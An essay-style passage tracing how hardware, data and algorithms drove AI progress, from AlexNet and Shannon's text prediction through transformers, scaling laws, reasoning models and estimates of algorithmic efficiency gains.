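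Their largest network had 12.1 million weights. It trained for 114.5 hours and misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, or 0.35 percent. A CPU would have needed about six months, given the fortyfold speedup they measured. The best earlier result, from a more complicated method, was 0.39 percent. A difference of four digits could easily be chance, but matching the record with such a simple method was a surprise.

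Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment only partly supports this. They stretched, rotated and wobbled the training digits differently on every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice, and they credited these deformations with keeping such a large network from memorising the digits. They took the wobbling technique from work published in 2003.

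### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, produced the result that changed the field. He trained a convolutional network on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled images. The annual ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each image, and the image counted as an error if none of them was correct.

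*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network, which soon became known as AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost around $500 each. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven similar networks and had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A single network had an error rate of about 18 percent, which would also have won.

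Training the 2012 network took far more computation than was available in 1989. The network had 630 million connections, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's 2012 contest slides, and it went through the training images about 90 times, so training took roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is more than six million times as much as LeCun's digit reader needed, and his workstation would have taken over 50,000 years to do it.

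AlexNet's success depended on labelled images as well as chips. Earlier collections held tens of thousands of pictures, and a network as large as AlexNet would have memorised them. Even 1.2 million were too few to prevent this on their own, so Krizhevsky trained on random crops and mirror images, and used dropout in two layers, which doubled the number of training steps. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) name two keys to the victory: the work of Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators in collecting the labelled images, and Krizhevsky's very efficient use of GPUs. They describe the network as basically the kind LeCun had been developing for years, with a few novelties.

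ReLUs were one of these novelties, at least in that few people had used them. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as the smooth function that most researchers used. If AlexNet gained as much, training it with the smooth function would have taken more than a month. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs. In Karpathy's tiny network, switching to ReLUs made almost no difference by itself. ReLUs dated from 1969 and had become valuable because networks were now large enough to need them.

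The runner-up had the same labelled images and could have bought the same graphics cards, so the remaining difference between the two entries was the winner's method, which many experts had already dismissed. A later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reprint also states that deep networks in the 1980s had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

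Others had reached the same point before AlexNet. Schmidhuber lists four image-recognition contests that his laboratory's GPU-trained convolutional network won between May 2011 and September 2012, including one on traffic signs in which it did better than people. LeCun says the vision community largely ignored such early results. The last year or two of the delay therefore seems to have been due to researchers' opinions rather than a lack of chips or data.

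Researchers have since moved from AlexNet to convolutional networks with fifty or more layers, and then to transformers. Leading commercial models in 2026 handle images and text together.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used this history to make a more general argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). She defines a hardware lottery as a case in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She calls the years when neural networks lacked suitable machines "the lost decades". CPUs handle long, varied lists of instructions well, but they fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which slows the large multiplications that networks need. The popular AI programming languages, Lisp and Prolog, were also better suited to programs that reason with logical rules than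 to neural networks.

Graphics chips fit Hooker's account because their designers wanted to sell games, and the companies that paid for their development had no interest in neural networks. Without these chips, researchers would have had to wait or spend more. A speedup of 40 to 70 times is about five to six doublings, so if CPUs had doubled in speed every two years, a laboratory with Krizhevsky's budget would have waited about ten to twelve years longer.

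But a rich company did not need to wait. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections that Google trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. At the speedups above, training AlexNet would have taken 450 to 800 days on one ordinary computer. Google's cluster might have finished in a few days, even with the efficiency lost by dividing the work. The following year, other researchers trained a network of similar size on three machines with four GPUs each. (Hooker counts four GPUs, but that is the number in one machine.) So GPUs largely determined who could do this work in 2012, and brought it within reach of a graduate student.

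The fit between the chips and the networks was also less accidental than the word "lottery" suggests, because processing a picture and drawing one both mean repeating a simple calculation at many points. Hooker notes that researchers had argued in the early 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Some engineers had built such machines. Around 1990 LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs made a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. It came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and cheques, but software on ordinary signal-processing chips replaced it. Sales to millions of gamers had paid for GPUs to become widely available and programmable for many tasks, and LeCun thinks this is why they succeeded where chips like ANNA had failed.

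The second half of Hooker's definition, that the winner is not better than its rivals, is much harder to test. Convolutional networks beat hand-designed methods by a wide margin on the same images, but nobody knows how well a neglected third method would have done on chips that suited it. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are difficult. Her best candidate for a method held back by hardware is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs, so researchers can't easily find out how good it would be at large scale.

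There is firmer evidence that hardware suits some designs better than others. When Raina and colleagues divided a network into many small overlapping patches, the GPU's speed advantage fell to about tenfold, because the work no longer consisted of a few large multiplications. Karpathy found that LeCun's network ran slower on one of Nvidia's AI chips than on his laptop, probably because the network was so small and processed one image at a time. Researchers who use GPUs therefore have a practical reason to prefer large, uniform networks, whatever their other merits.

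Since 2012 chip companies have deliberately designed their products to suit neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives, such as models that refine a whole passage of text at once instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, and recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, to create a market for it. That market would have to be large, because a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to produce, according to an estimate Hooker cites. She expects funding to be scarce for any idea without an obvious commercial use.

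## Language models: from Shannon's word prediction to GPT-3 and after

AlexNet learned from more than a million photographs that people had labelled one at a time. A language model, which is a program that learns to predict text, needs no labels because the next word of any passage is the right answer. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It can also write by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Shannon did this by hand in 1948, and GPT-3, the OpenAI model that convinced many researchers of the value of larger models, did it in 2020 after 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training. The task hardly changed in those seventy-two years, which makes it easier than usual to identify the other changes.

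### Shannon and his book

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) studied how far engineers could compress a message, which depends on how predictable it is. To show that English is partly predictable, he produced strings of letters that imitated it more and more closely. When he drew the 26 letters and the space at random, he got strings like "XFOML". When he made each letter depend on the two before it, he got strings that look like words, such as "PONDENOME" and "DEMONSTURES".

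Shannon produced most of his sample text without tables of statistics. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then turned to another page, read until he met the same letter, and wrote down the one that followed it. The same method works with words. One of his strings, in which each word depends only on the one before, contains the sequence "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He would have liked to go further, but "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

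A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. A given pair may appear only rarely in a book, and most triples do not appear in it at all.

Shannon's theory also supplied the score that researchers still use for language models. A model scores 1 bit if it gave the correct next symbol a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave a probability of one quarter. A model that guesses evenly among 27 symbols scores 4.75 bits each time. The average over a long text is the model's loss, and lower is better. The loss cannot fall below a certain level, called the entropy of the language, because writers do not always choose the most predictable word.

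In 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a passage. He concluded that English carries roughly one bit per letter when the reader knows the previous hundred letters. Nobody could have built a table of counts for contexts that long, since there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of a hundred symbols, so a machine would need another method to predict as well as a person.

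### From counting to attention

Engineers built n-gram models, which record how often each sequence of *n* words occurs in a collection of text and predict the next word from those counts. MIT FutureTech cites Candide, a translation system that IBM created in 1988 from the Canadian Hansard. This digitised record of parliamentary debates was just large enough for an n-gram model. By 2007 Google's engineers had counted sequences of up to five words in a text collection of two trillion words and punctuation marks.

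An n-gram model learns nothing about one sentence from another that uses different words. Training it on a thousand copies of "the dog chased the cat" does not help it predict "hound" or "kitten" in "the hound chased the kitten".

In 1990, Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California San Diego, described a network that could make such connections. His recurrent network read one word at a time and kept a list of numbers summarizing what it had read. At each step it combined this summary with the new word to update the summary and predict the next word. Elman trained it on two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. After training, its internal numbers for nouns were more like each other than like those for verbs, and those for animals formed their own group, although nobody had taught it any grammar.

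The network had about 32,000 weights and was trained on six passes over about 27,000 words. By the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, its training took 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. That is about half the compute used to train LeCun's digit reader, and one ten-trillionth of that used to train GPT-3.

Recurrent networks had trouble with longer passages, because corrections can shrink when passing back through the words, just as they can through the layers of a deep network. If each word multiplies the correction by 0.9, only 0.003 percent is left after a hundred words, so the network can't learn that an early word matters to a late one. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a remedy called long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM has memory cells that it changes mainly by adding to them, and small subnetworks called gates that learn when to write to a cell and when to use what it holds. A correction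 can pass back through a cell over hundreds of steps without fading.

An LSTM still has to finish one word before it starts the next, which wastes much of a graphics chip's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. Researchers at Google removed this restriction in 2017 with the transformer. For every token, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", the transformer can give "dog" a large weight when it processes "was", even though "cats" is closer.

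During training the whole passage is available from the start, so the chip can work on every position at the same time, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. Later experiments measured how much less computation a transformer needs than an LSTM to reach the same loss.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell very regularly as they grew. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a formula for each of three limits: the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of compute. When compute is the only limit, the loss is

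*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

Those returns are poor but predictable. A laboratory could train a series of small models, draw a line through the results and estimate how good a very expensive model would be before paying for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such a law describes a limited range and that its slope varies between experiments, so it is not a theorem.

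The formula must fail eventually, because it has no floor. With enough compute it predicts a loss of almost zero, which would mean that people always write the most predictable word. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists several later studies that added a constant and got a better fit. The most influential was by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the terms of their formula, which is

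*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the loss added by having only *N* parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only *D* tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated *E* as 1.69, *A* as 406.4, α as 0.34, *B* as 410.7 and β as 0.28. They measured loss per token using natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits.

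OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The table applies the 2022 formula to GPT-3 and to two other ways of spending compute.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
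| The same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.80 |

GPT-3's penalty for limited data is four times its penalty for limited size, so the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model more than five times as large but not quite doubled the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens for each parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on nearly every test, although Gopher was four times as large and had used about as much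 compute.

By the same formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3 with about 40 percent of the compute. Researchers at Epoch later found errors in the published constants, so the second decimals in the table are unreliable, but their check still supported the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The floor of 1.69 units equals 2.4 bits per token. A token of English averages about four characters, so the floor is about 0.6 bits per character. Shannon's 1951 estimate of about one bit per letter, based on a few people guessing letters, was the right order of magnitude.

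### What GPT-3 changed

GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but it had over a hundred times as many parameters. It could often do a task nobody had trained it for if the user began with a few worked examples. When OpenAI tested this with arithmetic, the full model got every two-digit addition right. A version with 13 billion parameters, trained by the same method on the same amount of text but with less compute because it was smaller, got only about half right.

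Karpathy described how GPT-3 changed his thinking in a 2024 remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. In about 2011, Karpathy recalled, AI seemed to need better algorithms. If someone had offered him a computer ten times as big, he said, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for." He learned from GPT-3 that training a bigger version of one kind of program would make it better at many practical tasks. From then on he knew exactly what he would do with the bigger computer, and better algorithms were "a bonus, not a necessity", though he added that this might not last.

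Karpathy's memory of 2011 is good evidence of what researchers felt, but weaker evidence of what was holding them back. Cireşan and colleagues had already shown in 2010 that an old method improved greatly on a faster chip, and in 2012 Krizhevsky put two graphics cards to excellent use. Most researchers did not have a program that could turn extra compute into better results, or did not know that they had one. A bigger computer helps little without such a program, as McCarthy had told Moravec, but once researchers have one, computing power limits their progress.

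### What a modern model would have cost

How early somebody could have paid for such a program depends partly on the price of computing. MIT FutureTech used its costs for ENIAC, Titan and the H100 to estimate the price of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a leading model in 2026. It assumed that ENIAC would run for nine years and Titan for seven.

| Hardware | Useful FLOP per second | Amount needed | Cost in today's money |
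|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (1946) | 500 | 700 trillion machines for nine years | $9 × 10²¹ |
| Titan (2012) | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ | 67 machines for seven years | $12 billion |
| Rented H100s (2026) | 4 × 10¹⁴ each | 70 million chip-hours | $105 million |

The first cost is about 70 million times the world's annual economic output. The estimate excludes memory, which would have been just as inadequate, since ENIAC could store only twenty numbers.

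The cost fell about 700 billion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, not the 719 trillion-fold given in the essay. The error also invalidates the essay's claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment did over those years. The essay's own investment growth rate of 1.5-fold a year compounds to 4 × 10¹¹ over the period, so the corrected ratio is less than two.

If the essay's yearly rates describe total training compute, as seems likely, cheaper hardware accounts for all the growth up to 2012, without any increase in spending. After 2012, growth of 4.3-fold a year multiplies compute by 700 million in fourteen years, while hardware became only 114 times cheaper, so spending must have grown about six million-fold. AlexNet allows a rough check. Krizhevsky's run cost perhaps $15 in electricity and wear on his two cards, and $105 million is seven million times as much. This strengthens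 MIT FutureTech's main conclusion that hardware determined the pace of growth until about 2012 and spending has determined it since.

GPT-3 was a much smaller project than a 2026 model. At the speed assumed in the table, Titan alone could have trained it in eighteen months, for about $38 million. Titan's graphics chips had enough memory, though programmers would have struggled to keep all 18,688 of them busy. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, would have taken about thirty years at a quarter of its peak speed, and a Cray-1 about 60 million years even at full speed. So a lack of computing power is enough to explain why nobody had a GPT-3 before about 2012, but it does not fully explain the next eight years. In 2012 the American government owned a suitable machine and Google had already collected more than enough text, but nobody had invented the transformer or had a scaling law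 to show that the money would be well spent.

### Are data and ideas products of cheap computing?

MIT FutureTech would dispute part of that, because it describes data and algorithms as "downstream of compute". On this view, faster machines would have brought both sooner.

There is a good case that advances in computing also made the training text available, since it needed cheap storage and cheap home computers. GPT-3's training text takes up about 1.2 million megabytes, which would have cost about $240 million to store at 1980 disk prices of around $200 a megabyte. Even digitising old books depends on programs that can recognise print, which are a product of AI research.

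Digital text was scarce before the internet, but computing power was far scarcer. Even without cheap computing, typists could have copied text from libraries, which held trillions of words in print long before 1980. A typist who works 2,000 hours a year at 60 words a minute produces about 7 million words, so copying out GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, or about 225 billion words, would take about 31,000 typists one year. At $40,000 each, that is $1.25 billion in today's money. A government could have afforded the typing and the disks in 1980, but training the model would have kept a million Cray-1s busy for sixty years.

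The web also contains billions of casual conversations, answered questions, and computer programs that typists could not have copied earlier, because people had not yet written them. MIT FutureTech concedes in a note that paying people for the hours they spent writing all this would have been very expensive. Hardware provided a place to write, and people wrote there without pay.

The claim is harder to accept as it stands for ideas. Google's smaller transformer of 2017 took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, only eight times as much as AlexNet. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards could have trained it in about six weeks in 2012, if somebody had thought of the design. Chinchilla is a similar case. OpenAI and DeepMind both had enough compute in 2020 to discover the right balance between model size and the amount of training text, but they went on building models that were too large for their data.

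Hardware influenced these discoveries. Google's researchers wanted a network that could process all the words at once because their chips ran fastest when working in parallel, and Hoffmann and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find their ratio. More compute would probably have led to both ideas sooner. But a student could have trained a transformer five years before anyone did, so the timing of a discovery does not depend on compute alone.

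### Reasoning models

Nearly all the compute used for GPT-3 went into training. The model used about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it generated, so a token in the answer to a hard sum took no more calculation than the word "the". A model can do more calculation on a problem by writing out its working, because each step becomes input for the next. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solved more problems when the prompt encouraged them to write out their working.

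Developers then began to train reasoning models, which are language models given further training by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model tries each problem many times, and the training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

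This takes a lot of inference compute. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer needs about a hundred times as much as it would for the answer alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, solved 12 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. When OpenAI had o1 make 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, it solved 83 percent. The trained model was the same, so those extra nine points came entirely from more inference compute. The 62-point gain over GPT-4o came from a mixture of a new training method, more training and longer answers.

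Extra reasoning does not always make a model more expensive to run overall. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published results for OpenAI's latest flagship model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the foundation's standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6 percent with medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,090, and 62.7 percent with maximum effort, at a cost of $26,098. The maximum setting cost less because Astra reasoned more before each move and needed fewer moves.

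### Whether scale is enough

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet with Krizhevsky and later co-founded OpenAI, has done as much as anyone to make networks bigger, but he now thinks the field needs new ideas again. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

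The table of predicted losses gives this some support. Going from GPT-3 to a 10²⁶ FLOP model takes about 320 times the compute and lowers the loss only from 2.00 to 1.80. It also takes 18 trillion tokens, which is most of the text on the public internet. Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, goes further. In *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (The Indian Express, 2026), she said that transformers no longer improve as they grow and that scaling laws are "broken now". The formulas do not support those claims, because they always predicted shrinking returns. Under the 2022 version, each tenfold increase in compute still removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss, though that may or may not be worth ten times the money.

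LeCun argues that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports his calculation that public internet text amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the comparison assumes that the eyes take in about 1.7 million bytes a second. He has founded a company to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions.

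Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, though. Most of those bytes are repetition, because one moment of vision looks almost exactly like the next, and children born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun's better argument is that people need so little practice. Transformer's reporter passed her driving test after about fifty hours of driving, while the software in Waymo's driverless taxis has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. More compute makes it practical to learn from that much driving, but it does not explain how a teenager learns from so little.

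In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Sam Altman called it "quite misguided" to bet against scaling language models, but admitted that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. He has also predicted a new design that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, welcomed this prediction and treated it as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The prediction does at least show that Altman does not expect scaling alone to be enough.

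Recent results have weakened the stronger versions of the sceptics' case. LeCun said in February 2026 that language models mostly store knowledge that people have already digested. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and said that the company's model Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, certified it a day later. The proof was new, so it was not the already digested knowledge LeCun had described. However, Alpöge had steered Claude towards the approach, and LeCun had already named mathematics as a field where language models are strong.

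ARC-AGI-3 is closer to testing what LeCun says language models cannot do, since a player has to predict the results of its actions. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down each game's rules in its own compact notation and using them to plan, so it had a sort of world model. The games are simple and turn-based, though, and a robot in a kitchen faces a much messier problem.

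The scores also do not show that scaling produced the improvement. Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 got so much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests practice on similar puzzles as a plausible reason, since Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. The software around a model also makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise old material. With similar features, Astra scored 99.9 percent instead of 62.7, and for less money. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model loses points for using more moves than a person, but not for how much it computes between them.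 ARC Prize publishes what each test run cost, but not how much compute went into training Astra, which one would need to know to work out how much of the climb from below 1 percent came from size.

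## Experiments that pair old machines with new methods, and old methods with new machines

Nobody outside OpenAI can study Astra's components separately. With older and smaller systems, though, researchers can run a new method on an old machine or an old method on a new one, as Hippke did with chess programs and Karpathy did with LeCun's digit reader. Similar work on language models suggests that an idea's value can depend on how much computing power its user has.

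### A transformer on a PDP-11

The arithmetic inside a transformer is mostly multiplication and addition, which computers could do long before 2017. In *ATTN/11* (2026), a programmer with the username dbrll wrote a tiny transformer for the PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer from the company that made the PDP-10, and trained it on the real machine. The transformer learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits. An ordinary program can do this in a line or two, but the transformer had to learn from examples that the first output depends on the eighth input, the second on the seventh, and so on. This is a fair test of the design, since attention is meant to choose which tokens to take information from.

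The network has one layer and 1,216 parameters, and it omits several parts of a normal transformer that this task does not need. The first version, in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours to train. dbrll then set a separate learning rate (the size of each correction) for each part of the network, and rewrote the program in the machine's assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic and a table of exponentials worked out in advance. The final version got every digit right after 350 steps, which took five and a half minutes. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* reports that an IBM computer of the 1960s trained the transformer too, but dbrll only estimated that training on that machine might take a week.

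The PDP-11 had 32 KB of memory, and the program used 19.2 KB of it, or about 157,000 bits. That is slightly less than the Manchester computer held when Turing wrote his 1950 paper. Training also needed little computation. If each step used one row of eight digits, as the program's memory layout suggests, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 20 million operations. Training Elman's 1990 network took more than a thousand times as many.

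So the computers of the 1970s could train a transformer, but not one that could write English. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and one pass through 10¹⁰ tokens, roughly the size of its training text, takes

6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰ = 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A Cray-1 of 1976, running at its peak speed, would have taken nearly 1,500 years to do this. The PDP-11, at the speed it reached on the digits, would have taken almost four million years.

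dbrll also knew from the start that transformers work, and checked the arithmetic in a prototype on a modern computer before writing the PDP-11 version. A programmer of the 1970s who had somehow thought of the design would have seen it reverse some digits, slowly, and would have had no particular reason to expect that a network a hundred thousand times larger could write a paragraph.

### Measuring a method by the compute it saves

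In 2020, the computer scientists Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested both pairings on the same set of problems. They used SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that solvers from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on hardware from 2019. For this task, about twenty years of better software improved results about as much as twenty years of better machines.

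For neural networks, researchers usually measure how much computation a new method saves, without testing it on an old machine. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match the new method. If the old method needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 4. If a second improvement halves the new requirement, the total gain is 8.

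Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much newer methods had reduced the compute needed to train image recognition networks. They retrained a series of published networks and found that by 2019 the best one could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute.

Ho and colleagues wanted a figure for language models over a longer period, and they estimated it from published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's size, amount of training text, and loss on standard collections of articles. They then fitted a variant of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token becomes more valuable each year:

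*L* = *A* / (*g*^*t* × *N*)^α + *B* / (*h*^*t* × *D*)^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly growth in what a parameter and a token are worth. The product *g* × *h* is the yearly gain in compute efficiency. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Carried through from 2014 to 2023, that makes a gain of about 22,000. (Later writers often date the same figure from 2012, when the earliest models in the collection appeared.)

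Nobody has observed a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues point out that no two models in their collection differ by even a factor of 10,000. Their 95 percent range for the halving time is also very wide, at 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that range allows a total gain of anywhere from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold.

Even with this large estimate for better methods, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

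### Looking for the 22,000

It should be possible to find a 22,000-fold gain by removing the improvements that produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried this at MIT FutureTech in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using a method called ablation. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

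Every measured gain was below a factor of two. The largest, 1.87, came from changing how the network rescales its numbers between stages. A better rule for adjusting the weights gave a gain of 1.67, a better way of encoding word order 1.44, and a newer type of neuron 1.17. Different schedules for reducing the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5 percent.

These gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate results. Their explanation is that a network's components suit one another, so an old part does worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplication.

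They had not tested better training data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Adding estimates for these from other studies brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

Those measurements came from very small training runs, of about 10¹⁵ FLOP. In many areas of computing, a better method saves more on a bigger problem. For example, a simple method of sorting a list of *n* items takes about *n*² steps, and a good one takes about *n* × log₂ *n*. The good method reduces the number of steps by a factor of 3 for ten items and 50,000 for a million. If the advantage of transformers over LSTMs also grows with scale, a small experiment will miss most of it.

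Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The avoidable part of the loss fell steadily for both as compute rose, but faster for transformers. Ten times the compute removed about 19 percent of the avoidable loss from a transformer and 14 percent from an LSTM. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM's compute must increase about 24 times to match the improvement a transformer gets from a tenfold increase.

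At the loss used in the ablations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the ratio was 29. Extending the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a ratio of about 77.

The older and newer transformers, by contrast, improved at nearly the same rate, so the small changes made after 2017 seem to help about equally at any size. The other gain that grew with compute came from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and text, because following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues wasted more compute as budgets rose. The table gives the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues for a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Its last column divides the total on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally.

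| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings | Share of doublings (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72 |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16 |
| All the other changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12 |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100 |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements would have totaled only about 20.

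### Why the credit does not divide

Suppose a new method is equivalent to having 10 times as much compute on a small compute budget, and 1,000 times as much on a budget a million times as large. A laboratory that moves from the old method and the small budget to the new method and the large one makes an advance equivalent to multiplying compute under the old method by a million times 1,000, or a billion. If the budget grew first, compute contributed a factor of a million and the method a factor of 1,000. If the method came first, it contributed a factor of 10 and compute a factor of 100 million. Both accounts are correct, so Ho and colleagues averaged over all the possible orders, which gives a definite answer but does not make the two contributions separate.

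The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison yearly progress is zero. Measured progress in methods can therefore be rapid in years when budgets grow but nobody has a new idea.

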